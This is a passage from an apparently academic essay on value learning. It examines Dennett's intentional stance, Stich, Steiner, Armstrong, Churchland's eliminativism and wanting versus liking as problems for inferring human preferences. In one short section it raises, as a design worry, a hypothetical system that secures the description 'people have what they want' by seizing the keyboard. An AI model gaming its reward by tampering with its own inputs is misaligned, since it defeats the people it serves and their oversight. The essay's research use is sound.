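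These defaults are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. An observer who begins by supposing that a man wants to live does not get that assumption from the man's behaviour. The procedure also has no separate step for intentions in Bratman's sense, so even a complete defence of it would support only belief and desire.

The intentional stance is most clearly useful where predicting from physics would be hard. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone. Anyone listening to her half of the conversation can tell that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and hears her ask the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The listener can then predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics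 could make the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

One can make this procedure succeed on anything. Dennett predicts that a lectern will not move because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and most wants to stay there. The prediction is correct, but Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because he already knew what it would do and chose the belief and desire to fit. The degenerate planner–reward pairs are likewise chosen to fit behaviour that is already known.

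McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment that the system might take itself to be in, with a success signal that the system cannot see. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents a belief and a goal together, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

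Every policy has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the policy is deterministic, there is also an environment in which it is the only optimal policy, because any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. The lectern is an example. A policy that involves chance can never be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. So finding a goal and belief that fit a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system is an agent.

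The framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a stranded hiker cares only about being rescued. She has fired her only flare, and there is a 90% chance that a rescue team saw it and will find her whatever she does next. She can't tell whether they saw it. If nobody did, her only chance of rescue is to climb to a hut, so she should climb. An observer who knows only her policy from that moment on could conclude that she is certain the flare failed, although she thinks there is only a 10% chance of that.

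McGregor and colleagues show that the observer can always update the beliefs it attributes to an unrestricted optimal agent by applying Bayes' rule to what the agent has sensed and done, and to the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this *value-laden filtering*. Alternatively, the observer can rewrite the goal so that success can occur only once, and then ordinary Bayesian updating works. The hiker's behaviour is the same either way, so the belief that a value learner attributes to her depends on how it has written down her goal. If an agent's memory is limited, there may be no such update. For example, a driver who can't remember which exits have gone by may do best by turning off at random, and no belief that updates by value-laden filtering fits that policy.

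The part of Dennett's view that a value learner needs most is a way to tell which permissible interpretations are better or more natural. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide one.

### Bars in the noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test. He prints six frames using one program, which makes ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white so that five black bars appear. The program also adds varying amounts of random noise. The bars are almost perfect in one frame, still visible in two frames with 25% noise, and gone in the last.

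Sending an exact copy of a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the bars and then identify the dots that break the pattern. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that 50 bits are enough to describe the bars and say how many dots break the pattern.

| Wrong dots | Bits to identify them | Total | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | about 70 | 120 | 780 |
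| 225 (25%) | about 725 | 775 | 125 |
| 450 (50%) | about 895 | 945 | none |

The second column assumes the most compact code available. For example, there are about 2⁷²⁵ ways to choose 225 dots out of 900, so specifying one of them takes about 725 bits.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By this test, the pattern of bars is real at 25% noise but not at 50%. A pattern can be real without anyone noticing it. If someone wrote out a noisy frame as hexadecimal digits, most people would see no order in it, although the data would be the same. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss.

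We often want a description of a pattern of dots that is much shorter than an exact copy, such as "bars, with 25% noise", and accept that it will get some dots wrong. Dennett thinks we make the same trade when we use folk psychology. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck without tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles, which would be hopelessly laborious. A pattern is real by this test if it gives us a shorter description, and a lectern's beliefs fail because "it stays put" already describes its behaviour completely.

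Dennett calls his position "mild realism". The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences written in a mental language. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett disagrees with both. Against Fodor, he prints more frames with similar bars, made by a program that never draws a bar but scatters dots more densely in some places than others and then repeatedly sharpens the contrast. Human behaviour could likewise fit beliefs and desires closely without the brain storing anything that resembles either. Against Rorty, he compares folk psychology with astrology, whose followers also think they see patterns in human affairs, though nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

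The whole defence depends on prediction, which Dennett considers central to folk psychology. He grants that we also use it to sympathise with people, organise our memories and interpret our emotions, but argues that we could do none of this if we could not predict each other. R. A. Sharpe objected that the lives in Proust's novels interest us for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Dennett agreed, but added that surprises are interesting only against a background of routine. He noted that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, and that the remaining moves make the game interesting.

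### Two observers and one woman

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Suppose Jones expects the dots to form bars and loses a quarter of his bets, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and loses only one in twenty. At even odds and a dollar a bet, Jones makes 50 cents per bet on average and Brown makes 90. But Brown's pattern takes a lot of calculation. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns more. Both make money, so in Dennett's view both patterns are real, and which is better depends on how much money errors lose and how much time calculation takes.

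Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline and have predicted her behavior equally well, but they sometimes lead to different predictions. Once, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks that two good interpretations could disagree about crucial cases and that no deeper fact would decide which one gave Ella's real beliefs. He still thinks an interpretation is wrong if it can be defended only with ever stranger stories.

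A forecaster can tolerate this because the errors average out over many bets, but someone trying to help Ella can't, because the two readings call for different actions on the night that matters most. Ella's example shows only that such ties are possible, and it is unclear how often they arise. In *True Believers*, Dennett called radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for systems as complex as human beings.

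### The boy at the lemonade stand

A boy selling lemonade gives a customer two cents too little change. If we assume that he is rational, he must either think that a quarter is worth 23 cents or be trying to cheat. Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in Stich, 2011) that hardly anyone would draw either conclusion. We would assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet.

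An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't miscalculate. Stich argues that if we replaced the ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's idealised one, we could no longer describe an astronaut who puts his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window, and the psychology of reasoning errors would become incoherent. Desires raise the same problem. For example, a man with a severe chocolate allergy stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it, knowing it will give him a week of painful hives.

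The lemonade case shows why this matters for value learning. An assistant that infers that the boy wants to cheat may help him cheat more subtly, while one that recognizes an arithmetic mistake will help him count. A strict version of the intentional stance is too rational, in the terms of Steiner's dilemma.

Dennett gives several replies, some in passages that Stich quotes. He argues that there is no principled reason to build any particular amount of error into the concept of belief. Doing so would be like adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. He also argues that we all predict our neighbours by correcting the ideal with what we have learned about how people go wrong, rather than by pure logic, but that these corrections rest on a framework that assumes rationality. In *True Believers*, he adds that when people contradict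 or deceive themselves, the stance yields no clear interpretation, and there is no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want.

The last reply may be correct as philosophy of mind, but it is little help to a value learner, which most needs an answer in cases like the man with the chocolate. The reply about corrections is more useful. Stich calls it the "soft line" and prefers it to the strict version. Evans and colleagues build their planners this way, starting with an ideal planner and adding specific weaknesses, such as failing to foresee temptation.

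However, the list of corrections has no obvious end. Elsewhere, Stich describes experiments in which people have to decide which envelopes to turn over to test a rule, such as that any envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They do badly with rules like this but much better with more realistic ones. A model of their errors therefore has to account for what they are reasoning about as well as the logical form of the problem.

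It is also unclear what the ideal is. Stich argues that evolution doesn't supply one, because natural selection favors useful beliefs, and some useful beliefs are false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will mostly be wrong about what is poisonous, but it may do very well in a place with plenty to eat. Logic and decision theory don't supply a complete ideal either. They don't settle, for example, whether a frog should believe that there is a fly on its right or only that there is food there, and Stich doubts that the question means much.

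Stich proposes that we measure other people against ourselves instead. Saying that someone believes it is raining means, roughly, that they are in a state like the one that would lead us to say so sincerely. This explains why we can make sense of familiar mistakes, while bizarre ones make us wonder whether we have understood the person. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data implied that the operation was dangerous, but he could not have seen this without a theorem that was proved six months later, so we excuse him. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes, and he fails to do so. If he says that he saw the light and remembered the rule but that it never occurred to him to act, we suspect he is hiding something. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but we treat them differently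 because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake and not Otto's.

Stich's account fits these cases better than Dennett's strict version. If Stich is right, the standard we use in folk psychology is an ordinary human being, and a machine can't derive that standard from logic or decision theory alone.

### Modelling people as people do

Steiner reaches a similar conclusion about value learning. People have preferences, but we can't find them among a person's atoms the way we find the charge of an electron. Preferences are part of how people think about each other, so a system meant to learn what people want has to acquire that way of thinking. Steiner calls this the problem of the artificial intentional stance.

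An artificial intentional stance has to model the whole world in terms of what it offers to people. An obvious simpler design is to train the system to model the world as accurately as it can, then add a rule that one object in this model, the user, is an agent with desires. Steiner thinks that this fails even for someone who simply wants to eat a strawberry, because the system would have nothing to connect a person with desires to a strawberry made of molecules. When people think about wanting a strawberry, they apply human categories to more than the person. They think of the strawberry as something one can pick, buy or be offered, and of eating as something that people do for pleasure or from hunger. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action *affordances*. Most people see a door as something they can open, and an experienced thief may also see ways of getting round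 the lock.

A related problem affects *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine and a person work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats its inputs as the choices of its human partner, but the keyboard, the person's upbringing, the weather and many other things also help to produce them. Steiner warns that a machine able to model much of this process may treat something other than the human being as its partner.

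Steiner argues that the usual way to improve a model, training it until its predictions are accurate, can't produce the intentional stance, because the stance is supposed to differ from the system's most accurate model. Suppose that people type descriptions of what people in videos want, and the system learns to predict those descriptions. The most accurate predictor will account for everything that affects the typing, including the typists' fatigue and typos. If the system then aims to bring about situations that get the description "people have what they want", it could succeed by taking control of the keyboard.

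Perhaps the system needs limits on how much it can calculate. Dennett's patterns are useful to us because we can't calculate much, so one might limit a machine in the same way and reward it for predicting people as well as it can. McGregor and colleagues also suspect that cognitive limits will help to pick out the natural interpretations. Steiner is sceptical, because an efficient model of people need not be the human one. The psychological models that people use have changed over history, so efficient models could vary at least that much. Dennett's own argument supports this doubt. If Jones and Brown can find different patterns that are both useful for prediction, a machine with senses and limits unlike ours can find a useful pattern that no human would recognise.

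Steiner concludes that the system needs information from people about how they understand people. This information should be detailed enough to get individuals right, but not so detailed that the result stops being a description in terms of beliefs and desires. Language models now get a lot of this information, because people explain what others want and why they act in much of what they write. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn how people use words like "believe" and "want". But it can predict people's descriptions of others accurately without accurately predicting what those others will do.

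Human descriptions also have defects. Dennett notes that language makes people state desires more precisely than they have them. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "How many?" If the waiter insists, the customer will name a number, but recording a preference for exactly that many beans would be a mistake. Rating scales and forced comparisons put people in a similar position. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for AI safety researchers, suggests that even the beliefs and desires we experience come from parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the whole. If so, a person who reports a desire is also interpreting, and could still be wrong despite having better access than an observer.

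### Armstrong's preference stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance from a *preference stance*. Dennett takes the intentional stance to predict behaviour. The preference stance treats something as having preferences that it may pursue badly, to find out what those preferences are so that someone can satisfy them. The two may involve the same steps in practice, since Dennett surely allows for people's biases when he deals with them. But they succeed under different conditions, because an interpretation that assigns someone the wrong preferences can still predict everything they do.

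A commenter called Veedrac accepted that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a planner–reward pair from its negated version, but thought we might still use it to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong replied that having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we choose for some purpose.

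We seem to predict people better once we understand what they want. Armstrong explains this by what he calls our empathy machine, the evolved ability to model others as beings like ourselves. Our goals, our beliefs about our goals and our expectations of how people behave evolved together, so using empathy to work out what someone wants also gives us a decent prediction of what they will do. An observer without this ability would have to build it from scratch. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism only because we already have a model of anger. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent system could predict human behaviour perfectly and decide, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

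This goes further than Dennett, who agrees that an observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but holds that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". On his view, a system that treats every human mistake as deliberate is wrong if it has to keep adding special desires to fit the data. Dennett's appeal to real patterns doesn't fully answer Armstrong, however, because the degenerate pairs predict people just as well as a sensible reading does and take barely more space to describe. Finding a compact description of someone's behavior can show that the behavior is orderly, but not which part of the description an assistant should serve.

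### When something else predicts better

Dennett accepts that predictions from the physical stance always beat those from the intentional stance in principle. He usually defends the intentional stance on the grounds that the physical one is far too laborious to use, and he says much the same to Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to supply something better. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage in which Dennett outlines an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires but that talk of them is "practically indispensable". That kind of indispensability is a weak reason to build beliefs and desires into a machine that can do without them. If a predictive model forecasts people more accurately and is practical to run, Dennett's usual defence favours using that model instead.

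Dennett has another argument that does not depend on how much effort prediction takes. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But Dennett argues that they have missed something real if they don't see that the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug in detail and does not realise that a different kind would also work.

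Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have made this the official justification of the stance. Under Bennett's "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only where they group together episodes that nothing simpler would unite. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains every episode, so there is no reason to mention wanting food. Another animal digs, chases, climbs or waits, depending on its surroundings. If these situations have in common only that they are like ones in which the animal could get food by acting as it does, we need the idea of getting food to describe them, and we may say that the animal wants food. The condition excludes the lectern, and Bennett thinks it explains why many people object to attributing beliefs to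 thermostats. It holds even if we know the complete mechanism behind every episode.

Such groupings are useful to an assistant. Someone who wants coffee and finds the café closed would be about as happy with another café, a vending machine or a flask from home. All of these provide coffee, and the assistant needs to know that this is what the person wants in order to help. A perfect predictive model would forecast that the person would accept each option, but its owner would have to ask about each one separately or work out what they have in common, which would mean recovering the desire.

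The unity condition alone can't distinguish a desire from its opposite. The same episodes would belong together if the person hated coffee and had a perverse tendency to seek out what they hate. Bennett answers that it is true by definition that, without evidence to the contrary, an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants. Someone who says that the person hates coffee and unfailingly goes after it is using "hates" in a new sense. This seems right, and it explains why the negated readings strike everyone as absurd. But it settles only cases in which nothing suggests that the person is acting against their own wishes. For the man with the chocolate allergy, the rule gives a starting point, but people disagree about the evidence to the contrary.

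The rule also comes from how people use the word "want", which suggests a justification that suits Steiner's position better than prediction does. Designers of value learners ask what people want, which is already a question in folk-psychological terms. A machine with other categories might forecast behaviour better, but someone would still have to translate its findings into those terms to answer the question. But usage varies. Dennett accepts that two cultures might attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person, and the same empathy that lets us recognise a friend's hunger also led people to believe in Thor. Designers who copy the human stance therefore have to decide whose version to copy and which of its errors to leave out.

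Any system that takes instructions has a further reason to model beliefs and desires. Dennett admits a flaw in his story about the Martians. If one of them bets against a human on who will make the better prediction, it must already treat that human as having beliefs and a wish to win. Anyone who wants to learn what an intelligent being knows cannot regard it only as a physical object. Similarly, an assistant that asks people what they would like, and takes "no, not that one" as a correction, has to treat their words as evidence of what they think and want, even if it has a better way of predicting what they will do next. It could use a purely predictive model to forecast tomorrow's queue at the café, and beliefs and desires to understand the person asking it for help.

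## What if belief and desire are the wrong categories?

An assistant that asks someone what she wants assumes that "want" describes something about her, which eliminativists doubt. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory of what goes on inside people, that it is probably false, and that a mature neuroscience will replace it as chemistry replaced alchemy. If he was right, a value learner built around belief and desire would be trying to infer states that people don't have.

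### Churchland's argument

People constantly explain and predict one another's behaviour, and Churchland argues that they could not do so without general laws, even if those laws are rough and unstated. According to one law he reconstructs, someone who desires that p, believes that q would bring about p, and is able to bring about q will do so, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another strategy. For example, a woman who wants to be warm and thinks closing the window would help will close it, unless she also wants fresh air or would rather fetch a jumper.

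The laws of folk psychology have the same form as the laws of physics. We complete "believes that p" with a proposition, as a physicist completes "has a mass of n" with a number. Physical laws use arithmetical relations between the numbers, and the laws of folk psychology use logical relations between the propositions. Churchland concludes that folk psychology is an ordinary empirical theory, so it could be false. He doesn't think introspection can save the theory, because noticing a belief in yourself means applying the theory to yourself. People once felt just as sure that they could see the sky turn every day, and they were wrong.

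He has three reasons for suspecting that the theory is false. One is that it leaves so much unexplained. We spend a third of our lives asleep, and folk psychology doesn't usefully explain why. It also fails to explain mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the speed of memory, or how someone manages to hit a moving car with a snowball. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. Folk psychology describes learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants and animals learn a great deal without language, and handling beliefs is itself a skill that a child has to learn.

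Another reason is the theory's history. People used to explain much of nature by mental states, such as the anger of the wind or the jealousy of the moon, but now they explain only human beings and the higher animals this way. Churchland argues that even there the theory has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and that we explain human behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did.

Churchland thinks folk psychology's greatest weakness is how poorly it fits with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into a single account of human beings, in which belief and desire so far have no place. He allows that neuroscience might still find something that matches them, and concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

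### Does a theory of action have to explain sleep?

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that nobody should expect a theory of why people act to also explain why they sleep or how they aim snowballs. Scientists have often been mistaken about what a theory ought to cover. Eighteenth-century chemists wanted one theory to explain both why metals shine and what compounds they form, and some criticised Lavoisier's chemistry for explaining only the compounds. Psychologists have also built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning from concepts that closely resemble belief and desire.

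This is a good defence of folk psychology's truth, but it leaves room for behaviour that beliefs and desires don't explain. A value learner that models people only in those terms will misinterpret that behaviour. For example, a man may forget his sister's birthday even though he cares about her. To infer his values correctly, the learner needs some account of how memory fails, and folk psychology supplies very little of one.

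Horgan and Woodward agree that folk psychology is unlikely to reduce neatly to neuroscience. Such a reduction would require rules that pair each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, so that the laws of folk psychology followed from those of neuroscience. But they argue that beliefs can exist without it. They draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that every particular mental event is some event in the brain, although no rule pairs the kinds. A man's decision to have lunch today might be one pattern of neural activity and his decision tomorrow quite a different one. Each would be entirely physical, and each could cause him to stand up. Because they hold that mental events are causes, they reject the idea that beliefs are merely useful fictions, a view they attribute to Dennett's work of the time.

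If Davidson's view is correct, nobody will ever find fixed rules for translating brain scans into desires. A value learner with a scanner would still have to interpret each person as a whole, much as an observer of behaviour does.

Functionalists defend belief and desire differently. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of, just as many different mechanisms can all be mousetraps. *In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) argues that this makes the evidence for beliefs unusually strong, because people plainly seem to satisfy the folk theory, while something like the Taj Mahal doesn't and so has no beliefs.

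Churchland had already attacked this kind of defence with a story about alchemists, who held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" to mean just the tendency to reflect light, to melt when heated, and so on. Many things have those tendencies, so chemistry could not have refuted alchemy. If redefining terms can rescue alchemy, then rescuing folk psychology the same way does little to show that folk psychology is right.

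The alchemy story shows that a functional definition is not enough unless it also groups things in a way that lets us predict new cases. Churchland thinks the alchemists' practical successes came more from the craft they learned as apprentices than from their theory. Defenders of folk psychology say it does let us predict new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* summarises their argument that the theory is probably roughly true because we predict each other so well. Eliminativists answer that people tend to overlook a familiar theory's failures until they have a better one. Settling this requires comparing folk psychology's predictions with those of a rival theory.

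### Has folk psychology stood still?

The charge of stagnation is the weakest of the three. Horgan and Woodward suggest that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were much more likely to explain behaviour by lasting character traits, while their descendants often explain it by the situation. They see the difference in literature, for example between Jane Austen and the twentieth-century novelist John Barth. People have also become more willing to explain behaviour by unconscious beliefs and motives. Steiner likewise writes in *The Artificial Intentional Stance* that people's psychological models "have changed over history". Part of Churchland's own evidence also suggests change, since people who stopped attributing anger to the wind had learned something about where the theory applies.

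Churchland could reply that these are changes of detail. Sophocles' audience would have had no trouble with the law about the woman and the window, and readers of Barth still rely on it. Both sides may be right, because the outline of the theory has lasted, while people have changed their views a good deal about which beliefs and desires to expect and what else interferes with them.

A value learner's conclusions depend on those details. Suppose a man snaps at a waiter. A system with nineteenth-century assumptions might infer that he enjoys humiliating people, while one with twentieth-century assumptions would consider whether he was late for a train. Both use belief and desire, but they reach different conclusions about what he wants.

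Horgan and Woodward also question whether lack of progress is a fault in folk psychology. People usually use it to explain why a particular person did a particular thing, not to discover new laws. We judge that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died of thirst on much the same grounds as people did a thousand years ago, and this is no reason to doubt those judgements.

### Can evidence refute an ideal?

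Some philosophers hold that no failed prediction could refute folk psychology, because it describes how a rational mind ought to work. On their view, a failed prediction shows only that people fall short of this ideal. Dennett's procedure puts this idea into practice by assuming rationality first and correcting afterwards.

Churchland answers that a law can use logical relations without describing an ideal, just as the gas law uses arithmetic without describing one. Folk psychology seems to describe an ideal only because we happen to approve of most of the patterns in it. We don't approve of all of them. For example, one of its laws is that people who want something with all their heart, and learn that it won't happen, will be shattered unless they are unusually strong. He adds that the laws attribute only modest rationality to people, so we can't blame the theory's failures mainly on people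 falling short of an ideal.

Churchland also doubts that beliefs and desires are the right terms for describing good thinking. Language came late in human evolution, and a brain is already doing a great deal of thinking when it acquires language. A theory that models thoughts on sentences may therefore describe only the surface of thinking. He expects a mature neuroscience to describe better what brains can do. People would then decide which kinds of activity to encourage as more "efficient, reliable, productive, or whatever".

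His answer succeeds against the claim that folk psychology is immune to evidence. But "or whatever" leaves open the question a value learner most needs to answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's point that someone has to supply a standard for preferences and mistakes applies equally to a description in terms of neurons. Churchland himself says that elimination would not end normative questions, but that people would have to ask them in other terms.

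The best-known objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. Critics say that asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must have at least one. Churchland replies with an example from his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that a person who denies the existence of vital spirit must be dead, and that a dead person's words mean nothing. That argument assumes that life requires vital spirit, which is what the person denies. Similarly, the objection to eliminativism assumes that assertion requires belief, which is part of the folk psychology that eliminativists reject.

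The reply shows that eliminativism isn't contradictory, but eliminativists still have to explain what people do when they assert, ask or agree. If nobody has desires, an assistant would also need that explanation to know what it learns when someone says "tea, please".

### A network with no separate beliefs

Churchland's appeal to neuroscience depended largely on future discoveries. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small system that seems to remember facts without having anything like beliefs. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs and, by similar reasoning, no desires, but they leave open whether it does work that way.

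According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each of which has a meaning and can cause things independently of the others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

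They trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, ten of them true, such as "dogs have fur", and six false, such as "fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connections and 5 biases, or 73 adjustable numbers in all. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged two sentences that were not among the sixteen, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

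No single part of this network stores "dogs have fur". Each number helps to encode many sentences, and many numbers contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask, as we do about Clouseau, whether one stored fact caused a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences stood for the extra fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature of their connections and units that someone could identify as that belief.

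The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random numbers usually end up with different connections even if they learn the same sentences. They might still have something in common at a more abstract level. A word processor scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet one can delete that sentence without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code of this kind in their network would seriously undermine their argument. In a 1994 reply mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Saidel argued that more sophisticated analysis can identify which stored information is causally relevant. Researchers have since edited single facts in much larger language models, although the edits often fail to carry over to facts that follow from them.

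Human memory also differs from the small network. If you tell Henry where the keys are, he usually remembers at once, without relearning everything else. An assistant that tells a customer the café is closed relies on the customer being able to do the same. However the brain does it, people can learn a single fact and act on it, and a model of people has to allow for that.

### How wrong does a theory have to be?

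Even if folk psychology were completely refuted, beliefs might still exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Ramsey and colleagues think it would be absurd to say Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets don't exist, although a few philosophers have entertained something like that idea. Phlogiston, by contrast, turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates the two cases, and call it a judgement call.

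Stich later decided that the debate over whether beliefs exist was fatally flawed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that no principled standard settles how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing. If he is right, the question has no clear answer, which is a problem for both sides. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which do not stop existing just because a science has no use for the concepts.

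An intermediate position, which philosophers call revisionary materialism, holds that science will keep some parts of folk psychology, change others and drop the rest. This seems the most likely outcome. If so, it is more useful for designers to investigate which of the things people call "desire" belong together than whether desires exist.

Churchland's own ideas about a replacement are deliberately speculative. In one, neuroscientists describe a person's state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of it. In another, people communicate by linking their brains directly. He calculates that the roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain can carry at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. A value learner with such a link would receive vastly more information about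 a person, but it would still need a way to decide what to do with that information. Existing research on motivation offers less exotic alternatives, which raise the same difficulty.

### Wanting without liking

Experiments on animals suggest that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, although we usually assume that the two go together. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the work of the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who compared liking to the palatability of food and wanting to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress wanting and leave liking intact, and others do the reverse.

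Wanting and liking normally change together. Rats dislike a very salty taste and avoid it, but when they are short of salt, they come to want it and like it. They begin to want it before they have tasted it in that condition, so their wanting is a good guide to what they are about to like. But in addiction, a person may crave something intensely and get little pleasure from it.

Ordinary talk of desire doesn't reliably distinguish wanting something from enjoying it. For example, a woman still scrolling through videos at one in the morning may want to keep scrolling even though she isn't enjoying it. An inverse reinforcement learner with a Boltzmann-rational planner would infer a high reward for the videos solely because she keeps choosing the next one. This supports Churchland to a limited extent, since the single category of desire covers two mechanisms. But we can describe this finding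 without giving up the everyday vocabulary, and most people recognise the distinction as soon as they hear it.

Sotala thinks an assistant should serve liking rather than wanting, because the values that matter to us seem to involve enjoyment, and wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion. He calls this a "preliminary conjecture". It gives a sensible result for the woman with the videos, but not in every case. A novelist may be miserable for most of the years a book takes and still be glad to have written it. A patient may want to hear a diagnosis that will give her no pleasure. An assistant that served only liking would talk the novelist out of the book and keep the diagnosis from the patient.

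A person can also want not to want something. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it. This judgement about one's own desires is neither a craving nor a pleasure. So at least three states can conflict, and a scan that measured them all perfectly would show only how strong each one was.

Behaviour doesn't always reveal what people believe, desire or intend. In a task called Less Is More, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and they get the treats from whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, although they understand the rule. A system that inferred preferences from the outcomes would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. A parent would say that they want more and can't stop themselves from pointing at what they want. This folk-psychological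 explanation is clearly better, and it needs the idea of limited self-control as well as desire.

### Predictions in place of desires

Predictive processing theories challenge the category of desire more directly. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by acting to make it come true. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts the feeling of holding it, and your arm moves to make the prediction correct.

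A prediction of this kind has the direction of fit of a belief when the brain revises it to match the world, and that of a desire when the brain acts to make it come true, so desire seems to have no separate role. The philosopher Andy Clark has called the result a "desert landscape", in which expectations replace goals and rewards. The psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press have argued that such theories leave important features of thought and behaviour unexplained. One old puzzle is why people don't stay in a dark room, where almost none of their predictions would be wrong.

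The usual answer is that people expect to be fed, warm and in company, so that a long stay in a dark room would surprise them very much. This seems to bring desires back under the name of expectations. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer accept that and see no harm in it. They examine active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with decisions, and find terms in its equations that correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly. The mathematics simply writes a desire as a probability:

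strength of desire for an outcome = ln P(outcome)

Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.9 to having coffee this morning and 0.1 to having none. The strength of her preference for coffee is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2. In a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, a reward difference of 2.2 produces the same odds of 9 to 1. Her model also contains ordinary forecasts, such as a probability of 0.3 that she will get coffee on a particular road. The 0.9 behaves like a desire because it stays fixed and guides her choice of road, whereas the 0.3 behaves like a belief because it changes when she hears that the café is closed.

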